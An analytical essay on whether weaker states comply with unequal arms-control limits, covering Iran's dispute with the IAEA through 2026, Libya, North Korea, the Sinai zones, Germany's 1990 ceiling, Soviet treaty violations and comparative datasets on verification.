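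An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect on 2 July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones. At the end of that month Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's procedure to restore UN sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement by 12 November. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

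Since the war of 2026 began, the only site the IAEA has inspected in Iran is the nuclear power station at Bushehr. In February it had seen satellite images of vehicles around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA also wants to visit a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked that month, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

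On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board's resolution of 10 June 2026 dates the finding of breach behind the report to 12 June 2025, before anyone bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The board then delayed the report for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusals since the bombing. Russia and China can veto any new penalty.

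Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors under threat. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by Trump to attack again, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 31 October Trump had named an underground nuclear site as a possible target. Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

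The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran's duty to admit inspectors does not lapse in wartime. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they add that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to stay away. This answers Najafi's earlier claim that access was "materially impossible", but not the fear of attack. If the fourth plant or the uranium survived, telling inspectors its location could make it a target. Iran therefore faces a severe transparency–security trade-off, as Iraq did over Saddam's palaces. But a government hiding uranium for a bomb would give the same reasons. Iran could ease the suspicion by admitting inspectors to the undamaged sites other than Bushehr, since those inspections would reveal less.

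### Whether to leave the treaty

Iran has so far stayed in the NPT. In September 2026 Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, a member of parliament, proposed an urgent bill to leave, arguing that after two attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could bring further harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026).

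A weak state without a bomb has good reason to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Iran gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, its enemies would conclude that they had little time left to act. Iran's continued membership is therefore probably poor evidence of its intentions, since a government planning a secret breakout would also want to stay.

Pressure to leave the NPT grew in November. On the 12th the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's NPT membership and defence strategy, as Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quotes another senior member of parliament in its headline. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, has died.

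Iran's government still says that it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification as part of a wider agreement. Trump and Iranian officials were negotiating quietly in early November, after Trump's party had lost heavily in the American midterm elections. But Iran's security chief ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), and by 21 November the talks had reportedly stalled over the issue. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 and lost the reward for doing so within three years, so it would naturally be slower to give up its stock again.

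### Libya gave up its programme

Iranian politicians who distrust such bargains can point to Libya. It joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment within weeks.

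It is hard to say whether Gaddafi acted from fear or for the reward. The talks began in March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, and sped up after Western governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October. But Libya had been seeking an end to sanctions since the 1990s and had offered to discuss its chemical weapons before the invasion. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The government that replaced Gaddafi found chemical weapons he had never declared, so Libya had not complied completely.

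In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft then bombed government forces for seven months. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

### North Korea kept going

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1993 the IAEA had found it in breach. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making bombs, and steps towards normal relations. The freeze held for eight years under inspection.

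Both sides fell short on the rest of the bargain. The reactors ran years behind schedule, while North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from Khan's network. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the United States stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its exit from the NPT in January 2003, and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. It has tested five more since, and independent analysts estimate that it has several dozen warheads.

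North Korea therefore broke out covertly and then withdrew openly. It has faced severe sanctions and isolation, but nobody has attacked it. Its nuclear weapons cannot be the only reason, because the United States also held back in 1994, when North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs. By then its artillery could already bombard Seoul, and it had a defence treaty with China. Iran had missiles and allied militias, but they did not prevent an attack on its nuclear sites.

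### Did leaders learn from this?

Leaders in Iran and North Korea said they had drawn lessons from Libya's disarmament. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. The same week, Khamenei mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West, and presented Iran's refusal to do the same as wise. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media cited the fates of Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi.

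These statements are evidence of what the leaders wanted people to believe, and both governments had already chosen their policies. North Korea had left the NPT and tested two nuclear devices before 2011, so the fall of Libya's government cannot have caused its breakout. Iran accepted the 2015 deal four years after Khamenei's speech. If Libya had convinced him that a weak state must never give up nuclear capacity, he probably would not have approved the deal.

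Libya's experience may still have influenced the terms of Iran's agreement. Libya had surrendered everything at once, but Iran insisted on keeping its enrichment plants and thousands of centrifuges, which let it restart quickly when the United States left. However, Iran had defended its right to enrich since long before 2011, so the speech may only have given it a better argument for an old position.

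In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, rejected the comparison, partly because Libya had only been at an early stage of nuclear development while North Korea already had nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the earlier speeches because the comparison arose during bargaining, weeks before a summit, though Kim was also trying to get better terms for North Korea.

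The reply to the usual lesson is that Gaddafi fell because of a revolt, not because he had disarmed. Rulers in Tunisia and Egypt lost power in the same months without any foreign bombing. The intervention in Libya followed his threats against rebel-held Benghazi and an Arab League request for a no-fly zone. Neither Britain nor the United States had promised in 2003 to protect him from his own people. His nuclear programme was also in poor shape, with many centrifuge parts still in boxes, so Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had kept the programme.

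A nuclear weapon would not have stopped Libya's uprising, but it might have made NATO reluctant to join in. A ruler deciding whether to disarm will care about the risk of intervention, even if Libya's disarmament and the intervention had separate causes. For Iran, its own experience since 2018 is probably a stronger lesson than Libya's. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal while Iran was complying, without a popular revolt to prompt it.

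### Cheating or broken promises?

On one reading of Iran's history, a weak state was attacked because it cheated. Iran hid its programme for years, refused to explain the uranium traces, restricted inspectors after 2021 and enriched far beyond civilian needs. Other governments had tried sanctions and diplomacy for two decades. On this view, Iran's own conduct caused its fear of attack, and dropping the demand for inspection would reward that conduct.

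The rival reading is that broken promises and force destroyed Iran's reason to comply. The order of events after 2018 favours this reading. Iran kept the limits until a year after the United States left, reduced its compliance after each new blow, and barred inspectors from the bombed sites only after the attacks. It was attacked twice while negotiating, so its government could reasonably doubt that talking or complying would keep it safe.

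Neither reading explains the whole record. Broken promises cannot explain why Iran ran a secret programme in the 1990s, or why it hid old evidence while the deal was working. The first reading fits poorly with the timing of the attacks. Iran's most serious known cheating, the suspected weapons programme that ended in 2003, brought sanctions, whereas the attacks came when Iran was accumulating uranium mostly in the open. IAEA inspectors had verified all but eight of the 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent.

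Iran probably built up that uranium stock partly as a bargaining chip, to win concessions from the United States in a new deal. If so, it misjudged the effect, because a stock large enough to win concessions also gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. They knew how much uranium there was because Iran still let inspectors measure it. The attacks destroyed much of the equipment that produced the uranium and ended the measurements.

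## Unequal limits that held and equal limits that were broken

The agreements with Germany after 1919, Iraq and Iran are famous partly because they broke down. Equally lopsided agreements that work attract less attention. Egypt has accepted limits on its army in Sinai since 1979, and Germany has kept to a ceiling on its armed forces since 1990. Russia accepted unequal naval limits in the Black Sea for fourteen years before renouncing them. Equal terms don't guarantee compliance either. Moscow secretly broke three treaties that held it to the same rules as the United States.

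### Sinai: limits that changed by consent

Israel captured the Sinai from Egypt in 1967 and still held most of it when the two countries made peace on 26 March 1979. Israel was much stronger than Egypt. According to an American assessment that the CIA later released, it could defeat all Arab forces, including Egypt's. The *Peace Treaty Between Israel and Egypt* (1979) returned the whole peninsula to Egypt within three years but limited the forces each country could keep near the border.

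| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the Suez Canal | One Egyptian division of up to 22,000 men, 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons |
| C | Eastern Sinai, beside the border | Egyptian civil police and international observers |
| D | A strip on the Israeli side | 4,000 Israeli infantry, without tanks or artillery |

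Israel's limits applied to a strip a few kilometres wide, while Egypt's covered a territory about twice the size of Belgium.

The treaty called for United Nations observers to check the zones at least twice a month, and within 48 hours whenever either side asked. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty and would have vetoed a UN force, so Egypt, Israel and the United States set up their own, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), and shared its costs. The MFO began work in April 1982. It reports its findings to both governments and has no power to punish either.

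Egypt was well rewarded for its restraint. Besides the land, it has received about $1.3 billion in American military aid in most years since the late 1980s, and a serious breach would put that aid at risk. Egypt also gave up little at first by accepting the limits. Israeli troops had occupied most of the area where it agreed to keep only a small garrison, so it could not have deployed a larger force there without another war.

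The limits became a problem after 2011, when jihadist groups in the Sinai stepped up their attacks. Either side may request changes to the security arrangements, but they take effect only if the other agrees. *Egypt on Twinned Mission to Secure Sinai and Halt the Gaza War*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, reports that Israel accepted Egyptian forces beyond those the treaty allows. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that this left the MFO monitoring limits that both parties had agreed, with American approval, to exceed. The two governments later announced a further increase in border troops, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt, Israel Agree on More Egypt Border Forces in Sinai*.

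Some Israelis think this flexibility has gone too far. Hagai Huberman, in an August 2026 opinion piece for the Israeli news site Arutz Sheva, claims that the Sinai limits have had no practical effect for a decade and that Israel has done nothing about it. His claim is hard to judge because outsiders cannot always tell which deployments Israel approved. In *The iron tracks of Sinai*, Ayoub (2026) wants Israel to watch a 500-kilometre railway project across the peninsula. The railway would let Egypt move tanks east quickly, but it breaks no limit, and the treaty commits both countries to consider new rail links.

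In 2024 Egyptian officials also accused Israel of violating the treaty when Israeli tanks took over the Gaza side of the border. Still, neither government has renounced the limits, and Egypt Today's *Egypt's FM holds talks with head of Multinational Force and Observers* (2026) reports that Egypt discussed closer cooperation with the MFO. The two countries fought four wars between 1948 and 1973 and have not fought one since.

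### Germany's ceiling of 1990

Germany accepted a ceiling on its armed forces as one of the conditions of reunification. On 12 September 1990, East and West Germany signed a final settlement in Moscow with the four powers that had occupied the country after 1945. The two German states committed to cut the united country's armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years and to have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In 1989 they had more than 600,000 soldiers between them. None of the four powers accepted a ceiling on its own forces in the settlement.

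In return, Germany regained full sovereignty, the Soviet Union promised to withdraw its troops by the end of 1994, and the united country could stay in NATO, which Moscow had resisted until that summer. Germany also had some say over its troop limit. Soviet negotiators proposed 200,000 to 250,000 in June, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered 370,000 in July. Germany paid the Soviet Union 12 billion marks, mainly to house the returning soldiers, and still considered the exchange a bargain.

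Kohl's government tried to keep the ceiling from looking like a punishment. Germany announced the figure itself, at talks in Vienna on conventional forces, and the settlement recorded Germany's expectation that other countries would limit their troops too. They did so in 1992, when the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) declared national ceilings. The Allies had raised a similar prospect at Versailles but never followed through.

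The settlement created no inspectorate, but the CFE Treaty's inspections and data exchanges did much of what one would have done. Germany's open politics and published budgets also made a secret army implausible. In *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe*, Lippert gives the agreement his top score for success and his bottom score for delegation, the authority states give an outside body to monitor or enforce the terms.

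The Soviet Union collapsed the next year, and Russia could hardly have forced Germany to comply. German forces nevertheless fell to about 340,000 by the mid-1990s and about 180,000 by the early 2020s. Most of that decline had little to do with the treaty, because Germany no longer faced a large army on its border and wanted to save money. The ceiling required a real cut at first but has hardly constrained Germany since. It could do so again, because Germany now plans for about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, with a much larger reserve.

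### The Black Sea clauses

Russia got much less for the limits it accepted in 1856. Britain, France, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire had defeated it in the Crimean War, and the Treaty of Paris closed the Black Sea to warships, except for six steamers of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels each for Russia and the Ottomans. Neither could have a naval arsenal on the coast. These terms were the same for both, but the Ottomans could keep a full fleet just outside the Black Sea, while Russia's nearest battleships were in the Baltic. Russia recovered Sevastopol and other occupied towns but lost territory near the Danube.

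Nobody inspected Russia's ports, but the treaty entitled other countries to post consuls there, and a battle fleet would have been hard to hide. The main safeguard was a separate promise by Britain, France and Austria to treat any breach of the settlement as a cause for war. Russia stayed within the numerical limits, though it subsidised a steamship company whose vessels could carry troops.

Alexander Gorchakov, the Russian foreign minister, spent years waiting for a chance to escape the clauses, and Prussia's defeat of France in 1870 gave him one. On 31 October, with the French emperor a prisoner and Paris under siege, he announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by them. Prussia supported Russia, Austria would not fight, and Britain objected mainly to the manner of the announcement. A conference in London declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent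 of the others, and in March 1871 the other parties agreed to release Russia from the clauses.

Russia was slow to use its freedom. It still had no real battle fleet in the Black Sea when it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877, and it began building battleships there only in 1883. Money was short, but the delay also suggests that Russia wanted to end the indignity at least as much as it wanted the ships. Like Germany when it rearmed in 1935, Russia openly broke the terms when the countries that might have enforced them could not or would not fight.

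### Three treaties with the same rules for both sides

On paper, the three treaties that Moscow broke favored neither superpower. Outsiders found some violations much sooner than others, depending on how visible they were.

| Treaty | Violation began | First outside evidence | Moscow's admission | What became of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1979 | 1992 | Still in force |
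| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1981 or 1982 | 1983 | 1989 | Lasted until 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 2008 | By 2013 | None | Ended in 2019 |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing or stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then expanded its own programme under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines. The convention has no inspectors, but a member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

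In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private because they did not want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

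The radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was much harder to hide because of its size. The ABM Treaty prohibited nationwide missile defences, so it required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) note in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that one of its buildings was 270 feet tall, yet American intelligence took a year or more to notice the construction.

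Former Soviet officials say that the legal site, at Norilsk in the far north, lay on permafrost and would have cost too much to build on. They expected the United States to regard the breach as a technicality. Pentagon officials suspected preparations for a nationwide defence. The CIA concluded in a published assessment that the radar mainly closed a gap in Soviet warning of a missile attack, which fits the Soviet officials' account better than the Pentagon's suspicion.

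Moscow first claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. It then offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The Reagan administration insisted that Moscow dismantle the radar but imposed no penalty specifically for it. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered more, since the American demand had barely changed in six years.

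The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspections continued until 2001. Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. According to American intelligence, Russia fired it at long range from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

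The United States made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres and accused the United States of breaching the treaty too, including by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. Years of talks failed to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The Trump administration also wanted to respond to China, which had many such missiles and had never joined the treaty.

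Lippert argues that leaving a treaty is a reasonable response to a serious violation when the treaty is a bargain between rivals, but would often be counterproductive when it sets a rule for the whole world. The two outcomes here fit that distinction. The United States left the INF Treaty, while no country left the Biological Weapons Convention over the Soviet programme, since withdrawing would only have weakened the ban. Arms control between the United States and Russia continued after the INF dispute, and in 2021 they extended the New START nuclear treaty for five years.

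### When the stronger side gives ground

Six cases cannot show how often a strong state will give up part of its lead. In a Leiden University study, Lippert and Becker found such concessions in seven of 29 European agreements. They theorize that the stronger side will concede something if it is short of money and either expects a peaceful period or thinks the military balance is dangerously unstable.

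The theory was right about 23 of the 29 agreements. Much of its success seems to come from whether the stronger side was short of money. By the study's coding, the stronger side made concessions in five of the nine agreements it signed when short of money, and in only two of the other twenty. One of those two was the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, in which Britain let the German fleet grow from 14 to 35 per cent of British tonnage. The victors of the First World War, by contrast, were short of money but conceded nothing to the states they had defeated. Lippert and Becker explain that the victors meant to reduce their own forces later, through the League of Nations.

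These results depend on Lippert and Becker's judgements about what governments believed, and they already knew the outcomes when they made them. Their choice of "stronger side" can also hide the inequality of most interest. For the Washington naval treaty, they treat Britain as the stronger party and count its acceptance of parity with the United States as the concession, so Japan's 60 per cent limit hardly affects the result.

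Lippert and Becker did not test whether concessions made agreements work better, but their cases can be roughly compared using the success scores in Lippert's 2024 article, which run from 0 to 1. Among the agreements in both sets, the six in which the stronger side made concessions average 0.57 and the other sixteen average 0.74, so concessions by the stronger side did not obviously help. However, the scores depend mainly on how long an agreement lasted and whether the parties went to war, not on compliance alone. The two groups also contain different kinds of agreements. Four of the six put numerical limits on great-power rivals, while many of the high scores went to buffer zones and demilitarised islands.

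### What such a small selection can prove

The Sinai and German limits are useful comparisons because they lasted, and the three Soviet and Russian violations are well known because someone discovered them. Cases chosen this way cannot show whether unequal agreements do better than equal ones on average. They do refute the claims that unequal limits always collapse and that equal limits remove the reason to cheat.

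The three broken treaties set equal terms for parties of unequal economic strength. The Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one, and Russia's was much smaller when it began testing the 9M729. The poorer side cheated each time, which counts against the claim that weaker states comply better. However, the same state, or its successor, committed all three violations, so its secretive government may explain them better than its relative weakness does. The United States also had less to give up under the biological weapons ban because it had renounced its own programme in 1969.

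Koch and colleagues run into a similar problem. From four cases of violation, including Versailles and Iraq, they conclude that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. They concede that the sample is skewed but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. Even if that is true, their conclusion needs a comparison with imposed agreements that states kept. They mention two, the disarmament of Germany and Japan after 1945, and attribute the success of both to a defeat so complete that leaders and the public came to accept the result.

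Comparing Germany after 1919 with Germany after 1990 avoids some of these difficulties. Germany evaded the 1919 limits and complied with the 1990 limits, though both were unequal and its neighbours feared its strength each time. But in 1990 Germany was a rich democracy under American protection and did not want to recover lost territory. The selection effect is strong here too, because within a few years Germany wanted a smaller army than the treaty allowed.

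## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve cases from the earlier sections. "Complied" refers to the weaker side during the years it was monitored. The last row groups the three treaties that set the same terms for Moscow and Washington.

| Weaker party and agreement | Power gap | Imposed or negotiated | Equalising weapons? | Monitoring | Weaker side complied while monitored? | Stronger side kept its part? | How it ended |
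|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Black Sea, 1856 | Moderate | Imposed | No | Consuls in ports | Yes | Mostly | Renounced 1870 |
| Germany, Versailles, 1919 | Very large, then shrinking | Imposed | No | Inspectors to 1927, then attachés and spies | Mostly, with secret breaches | Partly: no general disarmament | Renounced 1935 |
| Japan, naval treaties, 1922 | Large | Negotiated | No | Spies and newspapers | Battleships yes, cruisers no | Mostly | Expired 1936 after notice |
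| Germany, naval agreement, 1935 | Large at sea | Negotiated | Partly: submarines | Exchange of building plans | Total tonnage yes, ship size no | Yes | Renounced 1939 |
| Non-nuclear members, NPT, 1970 | Varies | Mostly negotiated | Yes | IAEA inspectors | Nearly all | Weakly | In force |
| Egypt, Sinai, 1979 | Large | Negotiated | No | Multinational observers | Yes, with agreed exceptions | Mostly | In force |
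| Germany, settlement of 1990 | Moderate, soon reversed | Negotiated | Partly: nuclear ban | Inspections under another treaty, open politics | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Iraq, Resolution 687, 1991 | Overwhelming | Imposed | Yes | Inspectors to 1998 and from 2002 | Disarmed, but hid and obstructed | No | Invasion 2003 |
| North Korea, Agreed Framework, 1994 | Overwhelming | Negotiated under threat | Yes | Inspectors at Yongbyon | Plutonium yes, enrichment no | Partly | Collapsed 2002–03 |
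| Libya, 2003 | Overwhelming | Negotiated under sanctions | Yes | Inspectors, removal of equipment | Mostly | Lifted sanctions, bombed in 2011 | Government fell 2011 |
| Iran, nuclear deal, 2015 | Overwhelming | Negotiated under sanctions | Yes | IAEA inspectors | Yes, until 2019 | No: US left in 2018 | Iran exceeded limits, then attacks |
| Soviet Union and Russia, three equal treaties | Moderate, later large | Negotiated | No | From none to inspectors | Broke all three | Mostly, though Russia disputes this | One in force, two ended by US exit |

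The twelve cases cannot establish a rate of compliance, because several are in the table for being famous, and arms agreements usually become famous by failing. Tanner's volume on defeated states also covers the limits on Italy, Finland and Austria after 1945, which few people outside those countries remember. Adding them would change any percentage calculated from the table.

### Compliance and the power gap over time

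If states comply because they are weak, a state should cheat more as it catches up with its rivals. Russia in the Black Sea comes closest to this pattern, since it kept its fleet within the limits for fourteen years and renounced them while France was losing a war. Yet Russia had not grown much stronger by then, whereas the coalition against it had broken up.

Germany after 1919 fits the claim only in part. Its army grew once the Allies lost the will to use force, but General Seeckt was planning the secret work by 1920, when Germany was at its weakest. Japan contradicts the claim, because it gave notice that it would leave its treaty just as new American ships were about to widen the gap. Iraq and Iran were far weaker than the United States throughout, so the gap cannot explain why each cooperated in some years and not in others. After 1990, Germany grew stronger relative to Moscow, while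 its army shrank to about half the permitted size.

Russia's record since the Cold War gives the claim some support. Moscow began testing its forbidden cruise missile in 2008, after a decade of economic growth. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue of treaties, notes that Russian compliance has sharply deteriorated in recent years. But Russia's relations with the West had worsened over the same period, and Russia had kept its military germ laboratories closed to foreigners even in the 1990s, when it was poorest.

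Compliance was more closely related to the stronger states' willingness to act than to their strength. Germany hid its violations while France might still invade, and Iraq readmitted inspectors under threat of invasion. Iran is the clear exception, because it began to exceed its limits after the United States increased the pressure.

### Weaker and stronger parties to the same treaty

Weaker states complied worse under the naval treaties, where Japan and Italy exceeded the cruiser limits by more than Britain or the United States did. Under the NPT, however, the 186 non-nuclear members have kept their promises better than the five nuclear-weapon states. Neither comparison is fair, because the naval ceilings hardly constrained the United States and the NPT requires far less of the nuclear-weapon states.

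A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare applied the same rule to all parties. It forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before the people on board were safe. Burns and Urquidi describe how Germany abandoned the rule in stages as it tried to blockade Britain, and how the United States dropped it on the first day of its war with Japan. Japan, which was much weaker than the United States, made no systematic use of submarines against merchant shipping, though Burns and Urquidi doubt that the protocol was the reason. Rules for fighting a war are a poor guide to limits in peacetime, but the episode still counts against the idea that stronger states keep their promises better.

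Counting violations also makes strong states look better, because they can usually leave a treaty openly instead of cheating on it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and had no reason to fear an attack as a result. Weak states often can't leave as safely, as Iran's debate over leaving the NPT showed. If they could, some of the secret cheating in the table might have been open withdrawal instead.

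### Unequal and equal agreements

Burns and Urquidi compared the arms agreements made between 1919 and 1939 and concluded that states violated the imposed ones and largely kept the negotiated ones. They overstate compliance with the negotiated ones. They report that all parties appear to have honoured the naval treaties, and they found no support for the charge, made at the Nuremberg trials, that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed size. The Mogami cruisers and the Bismarck are evidence to the contrary. A smaller difference remains, since the naval cheating made some ships heavier than allowed, whereas Germany under Versailles continued whole categories of forbidden work. But Versailles also demanded far more than the naval treaties did, so the difference may come from the depth of the cuts rather than from how the Allies obtained consent.

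Lippert's scores in *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* allow a rough check over a longer period. Nine of the 22 agreements set numerical limits on a country's forces as a whole, and these nine fall into four groups.

| Type of agreement | Scores (0 to 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on defeated states (after 1918, after 1945) and on Germany in 1990 | 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| Unequal naval limits (Washington, London, Anglo-German) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.13 |
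| Different ceilings for recent enemies (Balkans, 1996) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal limits for rival powers or blocs (INF, CFE) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 |

The seven unequal agreements average 0.54 and the two equal ones average 0.50, so inequality makes little difference on this measure. The unequal agreements include both the best and the worst scores.

But the scores do not measure compliance alone, and they may not reflect violations at all. The settlements after 1945 score 1, yet in a chapter of Tanner's volume, Mihály Fülöp describes blatant violations of the limits on Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which he traces to Moscow's preparations for war against Yugoslavia. Lippert himself thinks those settlements succeeded mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control. The three countries broke their limits because a powerful patron wanted them to, a possibility that the usual arguments about fear and resentment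 leave out.

The settlements after the two world wars also match on all four conditions that Lippert coded, such as national limits and an outside body to carry out the terms, but one scored 0.4 and the other 1. The Washington treaty and the German settlement of 1990 form a second pair with the same conditions and the same difference in scores. Something other than these conditions must explain the different outcomes. Lippert suggests that later studies might add differences in national military strength, which his dataset leaves out.

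### What the larger counts measure

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how far anyone checks compliance. They did this during a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University. The top category covers agreements under which an independent body with rights of access can confirm what states report. Below it are agreements under which states report on themselves without verification, then agreements that only let the parties raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent or about 50 agreements, has no oversight at all.

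Wan and colleagues also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The zero seems to depend on how they coded the treaties, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA inspections.

The analysis covers oversight, not compliance, so it cannot show whether states comply less with unmonitored agreements. The underlying database does not seem to record compliance either. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, it consists of datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, the mechanisms for verifying compliance, and the links between agreements. In about 50 agreements, nobody has the job of finding violations, so a clean record may not be evidence of compliance.

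Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile. This is true of some, but others never needed oversight. The treaties that demilitarised Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago under Norwegian rule, and parts of the border between Finland and Soviet Russia did not provide for inspections, and Burns and Urquidi found no evidence of violations.

Burns and Urquidi found that the interwar treaties with the most elaborate inspection had the most violations. This finding does not mean inspection is useless, because inspectors discover breaches that would otherwise stay hidden and mostly go where other states already expect cheating. Any comparison between the unmonitored 40 per cent and the rest would have the same problem.

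Germany in 1920 and Iraq in 1991 had to admit some of the most intrusive inspectors in history, even though trust was absent and only one side was vulnerable. These cases do not fit the view of Wan and colleagues that independent verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable, though that view may describe the last years of the Cold War. A very large power gap can also get inspectors into a country, but both cases show how hard it is to keep them there.

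Other datasets don't answer the question either. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, says there is little empirical information on how well arms agreements work. Nelson assembled about 42 negotiations from 1945 to 2010 and found that agreements last longer when they contain a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures. Nelson treats the CFE Treaty as an enduring success, whereas Lippert gives it 0.4. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, so Lippert's lower score looks more accurate today. An older thesis, *Arms control agreements*, also examines something other than compliance: military spending and conflict before and after treaties signed between 1816 and 1987.

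Kaplow's figure is the closest thing to a compliance rate, but it covers only the NPT, where about 5 per cent of non-nuclear members were violators.

### Does resentment cause cheating, or only exit?

Resentment mattered in Germany and Japan, where politicians and officers won support by attacking the treaties. But it does not reliably predict which states cheat. Germany disarmed at first despite its resentment, and the NPT's critics showed restraint. The Soviet Union cheated on treaties whose terms gave it no reason to feel humiliated.

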